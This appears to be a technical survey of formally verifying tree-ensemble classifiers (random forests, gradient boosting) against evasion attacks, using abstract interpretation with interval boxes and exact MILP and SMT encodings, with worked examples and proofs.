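# Verifying Tree-Ensemble Classifiers by Abstract Interpretation

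## Tree ensembles and what it means to verify one

A tree ensemble is a classifier that averages or sums the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are standard tools for tabular data such as sensor readings or network traffic statistics. Verifying such a classifier means proving that it behaves as required on every input in some set, for example that no small change to a given input alters its label. These sets usually contain too many inputs to test one by one. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing computer programs, instead computes with a description of the whole set. A box, which is a set of inputs defined by one interval per feature, is a convenient description for tree ensembles because the trees themselves divide the input space into boxes.

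Much of the interest in verification comes from security. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, list malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering among the fields that use tree ensembles and face adversaries. *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis* (2026), for instance, applies a random forest of 100 trees and several versions of gradient boosting to malware detection. Malware writers have an incentive to find a variant that the detector labels harmless. Altering an input after training to cause a misclassification is called an evasion attack.

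### Trees and leaf boxes

A decision tree takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features, and returns a stored output. Each internal node tests whether x_i ≤ k, where x_i is one feature and k is a fixed threshold. The input goes to the left child if the test holds and to the right child otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which stores the output, typically one number per class. Some trees use richer tests, such as a threshold on a weighted sum of features, but the leading software libraries normally build trees with one-feature tests (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*). The rest of this section assumes one-feature tests.

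The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, called its leaf box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) build these boxes from the root down in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. The root's box is the whole input space. Suppose a node's box has the interval (l, r] for feature i, which excludes l and includes r, and the node tests whether x_i ≤ k. The left child then gets the interval (l, min(r, k)] for that feature, and the right child gets (max(l, k), r]. The intervals for all other features stay the same.

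Each test therefore divides a box into two non-overlapping parts that together make up the original. Since the process begins with the whole space, the leaf boxes partition it, meaning that they cover it without overlapping. Every input lies in exactly one leaf box, and the tree returns the same output everywhere inside that box. A tree is thus a piecewise-constant function whose output can jump from one box to the next.

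A leaf box can include points that are not legitimate inputs. If a feature takes only whole-number values, as pixel brightness does, a leaf box with the interval (3.2, 3.8] for that feature contains no legitimate inputs.

### From many trees to one label

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, defined a random forest as a collection of randomised trees that each vote for one class, with the class that gets the most votes as the output. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and chooses each split from a random selection of features, which keeps the trees from all making the same mistakes. Many current implementations average the trees' scores instead of counting votes, which can give a different result. For example, if three trees give one class scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 and a second class scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the first class wins the vote by two to one, but the second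 has the higher average score, 0.57 to 0.43.

Gradient boosting trains its trees one after another. In *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), every leaf carries a number, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers from the leaves that the input reaches. Each new tree is fitted to reduce the error left by the current sum. A final function usually turns the sums into probabilities. With two classes it is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), applied to a single sum s. With more classes it is the softmax, which divides e^(s_i) for class i by the total of e^(s_j) over all classes j. Both functions are increasing, so they preserve the ranking of the classes, and the raw sums are enough to determine the label. With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of s.

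Once training is over, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble nearly disappears. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write both as

f(x) = p(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_B(x)),

where t₁ to t_B are the trees and p is a simple final step, namely division by B for a forest and the identity or softmax for boosting. A majority vote fits the same form if each leaf stores a 1 for its top class and a 0 for the others. A sum of piecewise-constant functions is again piecewise constant. Pick one leaf from each tree: wherever the chosen leaf boxes all overlap, the overlap is itself a box, and the ensemble's output is constant on it.

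The ensemble assigns each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the label. When classes tie for the highest score, Ranzato and Zanella let the classifier return the set of all tied labels, whereas Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani consider only classifiers that return exactly one label. The choice affects what counts as a successful attack. Ranzato and Zanella show a handwritten 7 that a forest of 100 trees labels correctly, and an altered copy on which 2 and 7 tie. The altered copy is a counterexample under their definition because the answer has changed from {7} to {2, 7}. If the classifier had to return a single label, the copy would be a counterexample only if the software broke the tie in favor of 2.

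### Stability, robustness and the region around an input

Let C(x) be the set of labels that the classifier gives to x, and let N be a set of inputs that contains x. The classifier is stable on N if the labels it gives to the inputs in N, taken together, are exactly C(x). When x has a single label, stability means that every input in N gets only that label. Robustness also requires the label of x to be correct, because a stable classifier can give every input in N the same wrong label.

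The usual choice for N is the set of all x' with

max_i |x_i − x'_i| ≤ ε,

that is, all inputs in which no feature differs from its original value by more than ε. Mathematicians call this distance the L∞ distance. The largest of several numbers is at most ε exactly when each of them is, so the condition amounts to x'_i lying in [x_i − ε, x_i + ε] for every i separately. That is one interval per feature, so the region is a box. It stays a box if ε differs between features, or if some features may not change at all, in which case their intervals shrink to single points. A region based on ordinary straight-line distance would be a ball, and a box could only approximate it.

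No classifier that uses more than one label can be stable around every possible input. As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observe, there is always a boundary between two classes, and inputs next to it change label under the slightest perturbation. Verifiers therefore check the regions around chosen inputs, usually those of a test set, and studies report the percentage that pass.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

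MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows the scale of the problem. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with whole-number brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If ε is 1, a change too small to see, each pixel can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, which gives 3^784 images, or roughly 10^374. The count is lower when some pixels are at 0 or 255, since those can change in only one direction. Even if every pixel were at one of these limits, there would still be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. When features are real numbers, the region contains infinitely many points, so they cannot all be listed.

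Testing can still prove that a classifier is unstable, since one counterexample is enough. Attack algorithms search for such counterexamples deliberately, but they can't prove stability either. Chen and colleagues compare attacks and proofs by considering the smallest change that alters the label. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of that change, a proof of stability gives a lower bound, and a failed attack gives neither.

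### One tree, checked by hand

Leaf boxes make it possible to cover the infinite region in a finite number of steps. As an invented example, an intrusion detector has two features and a single tree. The root tests x₁ ≤ 5, its left child tests x₂ ≤ 3, and its right child tests x₂ ≤ 8, which makes four leaves. The input to check, (4, 5), passes the root's test, fails x₂ ≤ 3, and lands in leaf B, which has the label "attack".

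| Leaf | Leaf box | Label | When the region around (4, 5) reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ ≤ 3 | benign | ε ≥ 2 |
| B | x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 3 | attack | always |
| C | x₁ > 5 and x₂ ≤ 8 | attack | ε > 1 |
| D | x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 8 | benign | ε > 3 |

For ε = 1 the region is [3, 5] × [4, 6]. Its right edge lies on the line x₁ = 5, where points still go left, so B is the only reachable leaf and the tree is stable. For ε = 1.5 the region is [2.5, 5.5] × [3.5, 6.5], so some inputs reach C instead of B. Both leaves have the label "attack", so the tree is still stable. For ε = 2 the region is [2, 6] × [3, 7], which includes the point (4, 3) in A. An attacker can avoid the "attack" label by lowering the second feature from 5 to 3.

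The last column uses a rule from Chen and colleagues, which finds how far each feature would have to move to enter a leaf's box and takes the largest of these distances. The smallest result among the leaves with a different label is the size of the smallest evasion, here 2. The exact definition of the region matters in this example, because Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define noise as strictly smaller than ε, so the tree would still be stable at ε = 2.

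The work of verifying a single tree grows in proportion to its number of nodes. An ensemble is harder because its label depends on a sum over the trees, so a verifier must consider which leaves can occur together. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani illustrate this with two small trees, one splitting at x ≤ 0 and the other at x ≤ 5. Their leaves can be paired in four ways, but only three pairs can occur, because no x is both at most 0 and greater than 5. With B trees of depth d, the number of combinations can reach 2^(dB), which is 2^250 for 25 trees of depth 10. Many of these combinations are impossible, but identifying them takes work, and the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

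### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a classifier is stable on a region, no counterexample exists there. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for every formal method. A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes fail to prove that a stable classifier is stable. Urban and Miné call this a false alarm, and someone has to examine it by other means.

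Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything never gives a false proof. It is harder to prove many true properties in a reasonable time. Incomplete methods save time by reasoning about a larger, simpler set that contains every output the classifier can produce. If this set contains no wrong label, the proof holds. If it does contain one, that label may come from an output that no input produces, so the verifier must analyze further or give up.

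Even a sound and complete verifier proves properties of a mathematical model of the classifier. Urban and Miné warn that complete methods for neural networks typically guarantee their results for real numbers, while computers round. In tree ensembles, rounding occurs when the software adds up scores, and it could change the predicted class when the top scores are nearly equal. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool VoTE deals with this by using 32-bit numbers and adding before dividing, as the training libraries do.

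### What is at stake in attack detection

Measurements of how easily attackers can evade tree ensembles vary widely. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) cites earlier work that found random forests and boosted trees highly vulnerable. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), the accuracy of a random forest trained on the UNSW-NB15 intrusion data set falls to almost zero once ε reaches 0.167.

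Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, obtained nearly the opposite result on a different intrusion data set, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, the ones that depend on what the attacking machine sends and when. Zaro first ran two searches for evasions. One tried only the two ends of each feature's interval, so it could miss evasions that need a value in between. The other tried values on either side of the thresholds but changed one feature at a time, so it could miss evasions that need several changes at once. Neither search could rule out evasion, so Zaro also ran an exact solver. With ε = 0.2, which lets a typical feature roughly double, the solver certified at least 99.8% of the sampled attack records for a random forest and 100.0% for an XGBoost model. Across all runs, including those with a larger ε,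 it found 55 real evasions and left 49 records undecided.

Zaro suspects that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker could not change, but has not checked. If so, the good result is due as much to the limits on the attacker as to the trees. The result also does not carry over to new kinds of attack. When Zaro left a family of attacks out of the training data, the forest detected on average 76.2% of the attacks in that family and XGBoost 40.2%. A proof of stability covers the region around a known input, and a new attack may lie well outside that region.

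## Galois connections and the box abstraction, from 1977

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, showed how to run a program on descriptions of sets of inputs, rather than on one input at a time, so that the resulting description covers every output the program could produce from those inputs. They saw this as a common foundation for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Intervals were part of this work from its earliest stage. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) reproduces Radhia Cousot's early notes on interval analysis.

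*Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) illustrates the method with a short program that steps through an array of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a counter i. The program sets i to 0 and then repeats three actions forever: use cell i, add 1 to i, and reset i to 0 if it has reached 10. An interval analysis starts with i in [0, 0]. Adding 1 gives [1, 1], so i is either 0 or 1 at the start of the next round, and the analysis enlarges the interval to [0, 1]. After more rounds the interval is [0, 9]. Adding 1 now gives [1, 10], the reset turns 10 into 0, and the result is [0, 9] again. Further rounds would not change the interval, so the analysis can stop. It has proved that the program never uses a cell outside the array, however long it runs.

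A fixpoint is a description that another round of calculation leaves unchanged, and the 1977 paper is largely about constructing or approximating fixpoints. Verifiers of tree ensembles don't need this part of the theory, because the ensembles have no loops and every input follows a finite path down each tree, so a single pass is enough. They do use the theory's account of how sets relate to their descriptions and when a calculation with descriptions can be trusted. Aircraft manufacturers already rely on that account for ordinary software. According to Urban and Miné, the analyser Astrée checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

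### Sets and their descriptions

The theory works with two ordered collections. One contains sets of concrete values, ordered by inclusion ⊆. The other, the abstract domain, contains descriptions, and a ⊑ b means that description a is at least as precise as description b. Both orderings are partial orders, which Miné defines by three properties:

- reflexivity: a ⊑ a for every a;
- transitivity: if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, then a ⊑ c;
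- antisymmetry: if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ a, then a = b.

The order is "partial" because some pairs are not comparable. If a variable ranges over [1, 9], then [0, 9] and [1, 10] are both correct descriptions, and neither is more precise. For closed intervals, [l₁, u₁] ⊑ [l₂, u₂] holds when l₂ ≤ l₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂, that is, when the first interval lies inside the second.

Two functions connect the collections. The concretisation γ maps a description to the set it stands for, so γ([2, 4]) is the set of all numbers from 2 to 4. The abstraction α maps a set to a description, so α({2, 3.1, 4}) = [2, 4]. The pair is a Galois connection if, for every set X and every description a,

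α(X) ⊑ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a).

The right-hand side means that a covers X. By the condition, the descriptions that cover X are therefore exactly α(X) and those coarser than it.

Several useful facts follow in a line or two each. Let a be α(X). The left-hand side becomes α(X) ⊑ α(X), which is true by reflexivity, so the right-hand side must be true as well:

X ⊆ γ(α(X)).

Abstraction can add values to a set but never removes any. In the example above, the interval [2, 4] keeps all three members of {2, 3.1, 4} and adds infinitely many other numbers, such as 2.7. If X is γ(a) instead, the right-hand side becomes γ(a) ⊆ γ(a), which always holds, so α(γ(a)) ⊑ a. This means that translating a description into a set and back gives a description at least as precise as the original.

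Both functions also preserve order. If X ⊆ Y, then X ⊆ Y ⊆ γ(α(Y)), so α(X) ⊑ α(Y) by the connection. If a ⊑ b, then α(γ(a)) ⊑ a ⊑ b, so γ(a) ⊆ γ(b), again by the connection.

### The best sound transformer

Let f be a function on concrete values, and write f(S) for the set of results when f is applied to every member of S. An abstract transformer g takes a description and returns a description. It is sound for f if

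f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)) for every description a.

This inclusion makes a proof possible. Suppose N is the set of inputs to check, a covers N, and every value in γ(g(a)) is acceptable. Then f(N) ⊆ f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)), so every output on N is acceptable. If γ(g(a)) contains an unacceptable value, the analysis is inconclusive.

The Galois connection also limits how precise a sound transformer can be. By the connection's defining condition, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)) holds exactly when α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ g(a), so a sound transformer can never return anything more precise than α(f(γ(a))). The function α∘f∘γ returns exactly this value for every a, which makes it the best sound transformer.

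The formula α∘f∘γ specifies a result, but computing it literally would mean applying f to every value in γ(a), and there may be infinitely many. The designer of an analysis has to find a way to get the same result without going through every value. For f(x) = x + 1 on intervals, adding 1 to both ends of [l, u] gives exactly that result.

Composing sound transformers gives a sound transformer, but composing the best transformers for two steps doesn't always give the best transformer for both steps together. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and a program sets y to x and then computes x − y. The best interval for y is [0, 1], and the best interval for the difference of two unrelated numbers in [0, 1] is [−1, 1]. The analysis therefore returns [−1, 1] even though x − y is always 0, because it keeps an interval for each variable but doesn't record that the two are equal. The same problem arises in tree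 ensembles because all the trees read the same input.

### Connection and insertion

Readers who look up the definition in the papers on VoTE will find a stronger condition. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, and Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, both require X ⊆ γ(α(X)) together with

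α(γ(a)) = a,

where an ordinary Galois connection guarantees only α(γ(a)) ⊑ a. The usual name for the stronger relation is a Galois insertion. It rules out different descriptions of the same set: if γ(a) = γ(b), then a = α(γ(a)) = α(γ(b)) = b.

When features are whole numbers, α and γ can form a Galois connection without forming a Galois insertion. Suppose γ returns only the whole numbers in an interval, as would be appropriate for pixel brightness. Then [0.5, 1.5] and [1, 1] both stand for the set {1}, and α({1}) is [1, 1]. Going from [0.5, 1.5] to a set and back therefore gives the more precise interval [1, 1], whereas an insertion would return the original interval. This case arises in silva because Ranzato and Zanella remove from γ(a) any points that are not legitimate inputs.

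The discrepancy does not affect the proofs. Every Galois insertion is also a Galois connection, so a domain that satisfies the stronger definition has all the properties derived above. A domain that satisfies only the weaker definition may contain redundant descriptions, but soundness depends on X ⊆ γ(α(X)), which holds under both definitions.

### Domains with no best description

A Galois connection gives every set a best description, but some useful domains do not have one for every set. The standard example is polyhedra, the sets of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. In two dimensions, they include all convex polygons. Any polygon drawn around a disc has corners that stick out beyond the disc, and cutting off a corner with a straight line gives a smaller polygon that still contains the disc. So there is no smallest polygon around the disc, and α has no value to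 return.

Even intervals can fail in this way if their ends must be rational numbers. The set of rationals whose square is less than 2 should have the upper end √2, which is not rational. For every rational number above √2, there is a smaller one that is also above √2, so the set has no smallest enclosing interval. Allowing real numbers as ends fixes the problem.

Ranzato and Zanella's definition of an abstract domain allows polyhedra because it doesn't require α. It requires only a collection of descriptions, an ordering, and a function γ that preserves the ordering. The ordering can be a preorder, so it need not be antisymmetric. Their definition of soundness uses γ but not α, as does the chain f(N) ⊆ f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)) that turns a sound analysis into a proof. The verifier can start with any description that covers N, such as a sixteen-sided polygon when N is a disc. Without α, the designer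 has no guarantee that the chosen description is the best one and can't use the formula α∘f∘γ as a target.

Ranzato and Zanella also define exactness using only γ. A transformer g is exact for f if f(γ(a)) = γ(g(a)), so its result contains no spurious values. A best transformer may still include spurious values if the domain has no description that exactly matches the true set of results.

### Calculating with intervals and boxes

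Törnblom and colleagues list the interval operations needed to analyze tree ensembles. The symbol ⊥, called bottom, stands for the empty set. In comparison results, 1 means true and 0 means false.

| Operation | Result for [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂] | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet ⊓ | [max(l₁, l₂), min(u₁, u₂)], or ⊥ if max(l₁, l₂) > min(u₁, u₂) | yes |
| Join ⊔ | [min(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)] | only if there is no gap between the intervals |
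| Addition + | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] | yes, for real numbers |
| Comparison > | [1, 1] if l₁ > u₂; [0, 0] if l₂ > u₁; otherwise [0, 1] | except when u₁ = l₂ |

The meet of two intervals, written ⊓, is their overlap. (The 2021 paper calls ⊓ a join but uses it for intersection.) The overlap is always either an interval or empty, so the meet is exact.

The join, or hull, is the smallest interval that covers both of its arguments, and it fills in any gap between them. The hull of [0, 1] and [3, 4] is [0, 4], which includes 2. In an example from Miné, a program reads x from [−10, 10], handles x = 0 separately, and otherwise divides x by its absolute value. The division is safe, but no interval can represent [−10, 10] without 0, so the analysis keeps the whole interval and raises a false alarm about a possible division by zero.

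Interval addition is exact for real numbers that vary independently, but computers round, so an interval analysis has to bound the rounded sums. Rounding to the nearest available number never reverses the order of two numbers. So if v is in [l₁, u₁] and w is in [l₂, u₂], the inequalities l₁ + l₂ ≤ v + w ≤ u₁ + u₂ still hold after all three sums are rounded. The same argument covers every later addition, provided the analysis adds the trees' outputs in the same order and with the same precision as the classifier. It therefore matters that VoTE copies the arithmetic of the training libraries.

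The listed comparison rule is sound but not the best possible, because it is imprecise at ties. For [0.5, 0.5] > [0.5, 0.5] it returns [0, 1], meaning "undecided", even though 0.5 > 0.5 is false. Returning [0, 0] whenever l₂ ≥ u₁, instead of l₂ > u₁, would fix this.

For boxes, the order and the meet work feature by feature. If the intervals of two boxes don't overlap for some feature, the boxes have no point in common and their meet is ⊥. The best box for a set of points takes the hull of their values in each feature separately, so it doesn't record how features vary together. For the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the best box is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains (0, 1). Octagons and other domains keep some of these relations, which makes them suitable for trees whose tests combine several features, though trees with one-feature tests don't need them.

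### Why thresholds call for half-open intervals

Over the real numbers, a split at k separates (−∞, k] from (k, +∞). A domain of closed intervals cannot represent the second set exactly, because that set excludes its endpoint k. The smallest closed interval containing it is [k, +∞), which also includes k.

Including one extra point in an interval can make a true property unprovable. For example, a tree might return +2 if x ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise. Every input in [2, 3] goes left, but if the domain describes the right-hand leaf as [3, +∞), that description also contains 3, so the analysis has to allow for an output of −1. Shrinking the input interval to [3, 3] doesn't help, because the descriptions of both leaves contain 3. A verifier built on closed intervals of real numbers would be sound, but it could never prove that the tree returns +2 at x = 3.

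Ranzato and Zanella avoid the problem by letting each end of an interval be open or closed. At a split on feature i, silva follows the left branch by taking the meet of the i-th interval with (−∞, k], and the right branch by taking its meet with (k, +∞). Both operations are exact, so repeating them along a path from the root to a leaf gives the exact leaf box.

Floating-point numbers offer another solution, because there are finitely many of them, so each one below the largest has a next number above it. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 3 is about 3.00000024. An input in that format is greater than 3 exactly when it is at least that number, so a closed interval that starts there describes the right-hand leaf with no error. Törnblom and colleagues use closed intervals and take floating-point numbers as their example of concrete values. The same method turns a strict limit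 on noise, such as "smaller than ε", into a closed interval. It would not work for the rational numbers used in the 2021 paper's definition of trees, since there is no smallest rational number above k.

### From the leaves to the whole ensemble

With these operations, a verifier can evaluate a tree on a whole box of inputs. Write the tree T as a list of pairs (X_i, y_i), where X_i is the set of inputs that reach leaf i and y_i is the output stored there. For a box B, Törnblom and colleagues define the tree transformer as

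t̂(B) = α({y_i : B ⊓ α(X_i) ≠ ⊥}).

The transformer finds every leaf whose box overlaps with B and returns the hull of those leaves' outputs. If each leaf stores one number per class, it computes a separate hull for each class. A program can find the overlapping leaves without comparing B with every leaf. It starts at the root and follows both branches of a split when B contains inputs on both sides of the threshold, and one branch otherwise.

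The ensemble transformer adds the hulls:

f̂(B) = t̂₁(B) + t̂₂(B) + … + t̂_B(B),

where the subscript B in the last term is the number of trees, as in the formula for f in the previous section. If the classifier applies an increasing function to the sum, such as the sigmoid or division by the number of trees, the analysis applies it to both ends of the interval.

The result is sound for the whole box. Let x be any input in γ(B). In a given tree, x reaches exactly one leaf i, so x ∈ X_i and the tree's output is t(x) = y_i. Since X_i ⊆ γ(α(X_i)), x lies in both γ(B) and γ(α(X_i)). The meet of two boxes contains every point they share, so x ∈ γ(B ⊓ α(X_i)). The meet is therefore not ⊥, and the transformer collects y_i. The hull contains every collected value, so t(x) ∈ γ(t̂(B)).

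This holds in every tree, so if [l_j, u_j] is the hull for the j-th tree, then l_j ≤ t_j(x) ≤ u_j for every j. Summing over the trees gives Σ_j l_j ≤ f(x) ≤ Σ_j u_j. Since x was an arbitrary member of γ(B), the interval f̂(B) contains the ensemble's output for every input in the box. With several classes, the same argument applies to each class's score.

In the 2023 paper, Törnblom and colleagues define soundness, which they call being conservative, for whole sets of inputs. Their lemma about the tree transformer, however, states and proves only that t(x) ∈ γ(t̂(α({x}))), the case in which the box contains one point. A verifier runs the transformer on boxes with many points, so it needs the more general result. That result follows easily, because any leaf that overlaps α({x}) also overlaps every larger box containing x, so the hull for the larger box includes the hull for the single point.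 In the 2021 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state the condition for whole sets, but they assume a transformer that satisfies it and don't construct one.

For a single tree with one number per leaf, the transformer is the best possible, provided that the leaf boxes are exact and all their points are legitimate inputs. Under these conditions, it collects an output only if some input in B produces it, so the hull of the collected outputs is α(t(γ(B))). Any avoidable loss of precision must therefore come from adding the trees' outputs.

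### Two trees with an inconclusive sum

Two trees with a single feature x are enough to show that loss. Tree 1 returns +2 if x ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise. Tree 2 returns −1 if x ≤ 2.5 and +2 otherwise. The classifier labels an input "positive" if the two outputs sum to more than 0. The inputs to check are all x in [2, 4].

The interval [2, 4] overlaps with both leaves of tree 1, whose outputs are +2 and −1, so the hull is [−1, 2]. It also overlaps with both leaves of tree 2, whose outputs are −1 and +2, so that hull is [−1, 2] as well. Their sum is

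[−1, 2] + [−1, 2] = [−2, 4].

Comparing [−2, 4] with 0 gives [0, 1], meaning "undecided". The analysis therefore cannot rule out a negative label for some inputs, although listing the pairs of leaves shows that no input gets one.

| Leaf of tree 1 | Leaf of tree 2 | Sum | Inputs in [2, 4] that reach both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 3, output +2 | x ≤ 2.5, output −1 | 1 | [2, 2.5] |
| x ≤ 3, output +2 | x > 2.5, output +2 | 4 | (2.5, 3] |
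| x > 3, output −1 | x > 2.5, output +2 | 1 | (3, 4] |
| x > 3, output −1 | x ≤ 2.5, output −1 | −2 | none |

The sum is always 1 or 4, so the classifier is stable on [2, 4]. In fact, it labels every real number "positive". The lower end of −2 comes from the pair in the last row. Each of the two leaves is reachable from [2, 4], but reaching both would require an input that is greater than 3 and at most 2.5. Reducing each tree to a hull discarded the information about which inputs lead to which output, so the analysis could not rule out the two lowest outputs occurring together.

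The same thing can happen in an ensemble of any size. The lower end of the summed interval is the sum of each tree's lowest reachable output, whether or not those leaves can occur together. If they can, the lower end is the true minimum. The numbers that a hull adds between the real outputs, such as 0.5 in [−1, 2], cause no false alarms here because they don't change the lowest or highest value. So if a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of one sum, its only false alarms come from infeasible combinations of leaves and from points in the box that are not legitimate inputs.

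The best transformer for the ensemble, α∘f∘γ, would return [1, 4] in the example and prove stability. However, the lower end of its output shows whether the sum can ever fall to 0 or below, so an efficient way to compute it for every ensemble would also efficiently solve the NP-complete verification problem. Adding the hulls avoids this difficulty because it doesn't examine combinations of leaves. With 25 trees of depth 10, it visits at most 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 leaves, compared with up to 2^250 combinations.

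With three or more classes, the analysis can lose precision even on a single tree, because the output is a box with one interval per class. Suppose a box of inputs reaches two leaves, which store the scores (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.38, 0.30, 0.32). The first class wins in both. The hulls are [0.38, 0.50] for the first class, [0.30, 0.40] for the second and [0.10, 0.32] for the third. Comparing these intervals is inconclusive because the second class's upper bound, 0.40, exceeds the first class's lower bound, 0.38, even though those two scores come from different leaves. An analysis could avoid this false alarm by bounding the difference between the first two scores, which is 0.10 in one leaf and 0.08 in the other, so it is always positive.

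Neither kind of false alarm can occur on a box that reaches only one leaf in each tree, because each hull is then a single number. VoTE and silva therefore split a box that gives an inconclusive result and analyse the pieces.

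## Exact methods and the cost of exactness, from 2016

Adding the trees' intervals is fast because it ignores which leaves can occur together. An exact method must determine which ones can, and no known method does so quickly for every ensemble. Since 2016, researchers have used general-purpose solvers, searched the combinations of leaves directly, and trained ensembles in which every combination of reachable leaves can occur.

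### The hardness proof

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015, presented at a conference in 2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input makes an ensemble's sum positive is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input takes one evaluation of the ensemble, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, they translate 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂".

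Suppose the formula has m clauses. Each variable becomes a feature, and x_i > 0.5 means that variable i is true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables, and exactly one path makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path with x₀ ≤ 0.5, x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5. The leaf on that path stores −m, and all the other leaves store 1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the trees sum to m. If it violates at least one, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. So the sum can be positive exactly when the formula has a solution.

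The same construction covers stability on a box. If the input has every feature at 0.5, which stands for "all false", and ε is 0.5, the region contains every possible assignment. If "all false" does not satisfy the formula, the sum at that input is negative, and the ensemble is stable on the region exactly when the formula has no solution.

This result concerns the worst case. Ordinarily trained ensembles may be easier, and Kantchelian and colleagues built an exact method to find out.

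### Encoding an ensemble for a solver

Their method uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A program of this kind minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Here the expression is the distance between the original input x and an altered input x', and the inequalities force x' to have a different label. The program has these variables:

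- for each distinct test x'_k ≤ τ in the ensemble, a variable p that is 1 if the test holds and 0 if it fails;
- for each leaf, a variable l between 0 and 1 that equals 1 if x' reaches the leaf;
- for the L∞ distance, one more variable b, which bounds the change in every feature.

Tests on the same feature must be consistent. If τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K are the thresholds for one feature, then x'_k ≤ τ₁ implies x'_k ≤ τ₂, and so on, so p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.

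The next constraints connect tests to leaves. In each tree the leaf variables sum to 1. At the root, the leaf variables on the "true" side sum to the root's p. At any other node the program requires only that

(sum of l on the true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of l on the false side),

because x' may never reach that node, and then all the leaves below it are 0 whatever the test's result. Once the p variables are 0 or 1, these constraints force the l variables to be 0 or 1 as well, so the solver has to try out values only for the tests. A final inequality says that the label changes. If the original sum is negative, it is Σ v_i l_i ≥ 0, where v_i is the output stored at leaf i.

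The distance also depends only on the tests. The thresholds cut each feature's range into intervals, and x' can take the value in its interval that is closest to x. Each interval therefore adds a fixed amount to the distance, which the program encodes as a weighted sum of the p variables. Some intervals do not include their nearest endpoint, so Kantchelian and colleagues step past it by 0.0001, roughly the solver's numerical tolerance. The answer is exact to within about that amount.

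The two trees from the previous section show what the encoding gains over interval addition. Tree 1 returns +2 if x ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise, and tree 2 returns −1 if x ≤ 2.5 and +2 otherwise. Let p₁ stand for x ≤ 2.5 and p₂ for x ≤ 3. Substituting the tests for the leaves gives a sum of

2p₂ − (1 − p₂) − p₁ + 2(1 − p₁) = 1 + 3(p₂ − p₁).

A negative label would need this to be 0 or less, so p₁ would have to exceed p₂. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ rules that out, so the program has no solution. This proves that the ensemble is stable, which interval addition could not do.

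A MILP can also include constraints on the data that no box can express. For example, if K yes/no features encode a choice among K options, exactly one of them is 1. If p_i is 1 when x_i ≤ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the constraint is Σ p_i = K − 1.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the exact method on images of the digits 2 and 6, with 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a forest of 80 trees. On 100 test images, both ensembles were easier to evade than the linear models, neural network and support vector machine. The margin over the neural network and support vector machine is less certain, because they had only attacks for those models, and attacks may miss the smallest evasion. They then trained a second boosted model to resist evasion, using more than 11 million altered images. The solver had not finished on this model after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best evasion it found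 in an hour.

VeriGB, which Einziger and colleagues published in 2019, uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic has a solution. A direct encoding gives each tree an output variable y and writes one implication per leaf. For tree 1 these are "if x ≤ 3 then y₁ = 2" and "if x > 3 then y₁ = −1". The encoding also includes the limits on x and the condition y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any it finds are a counterexample, and a result that none exist is a proof. Chen and colleagues point out that the natural SMT formulation is also NP-complete, so changing the solver does not avoid the hardness result.

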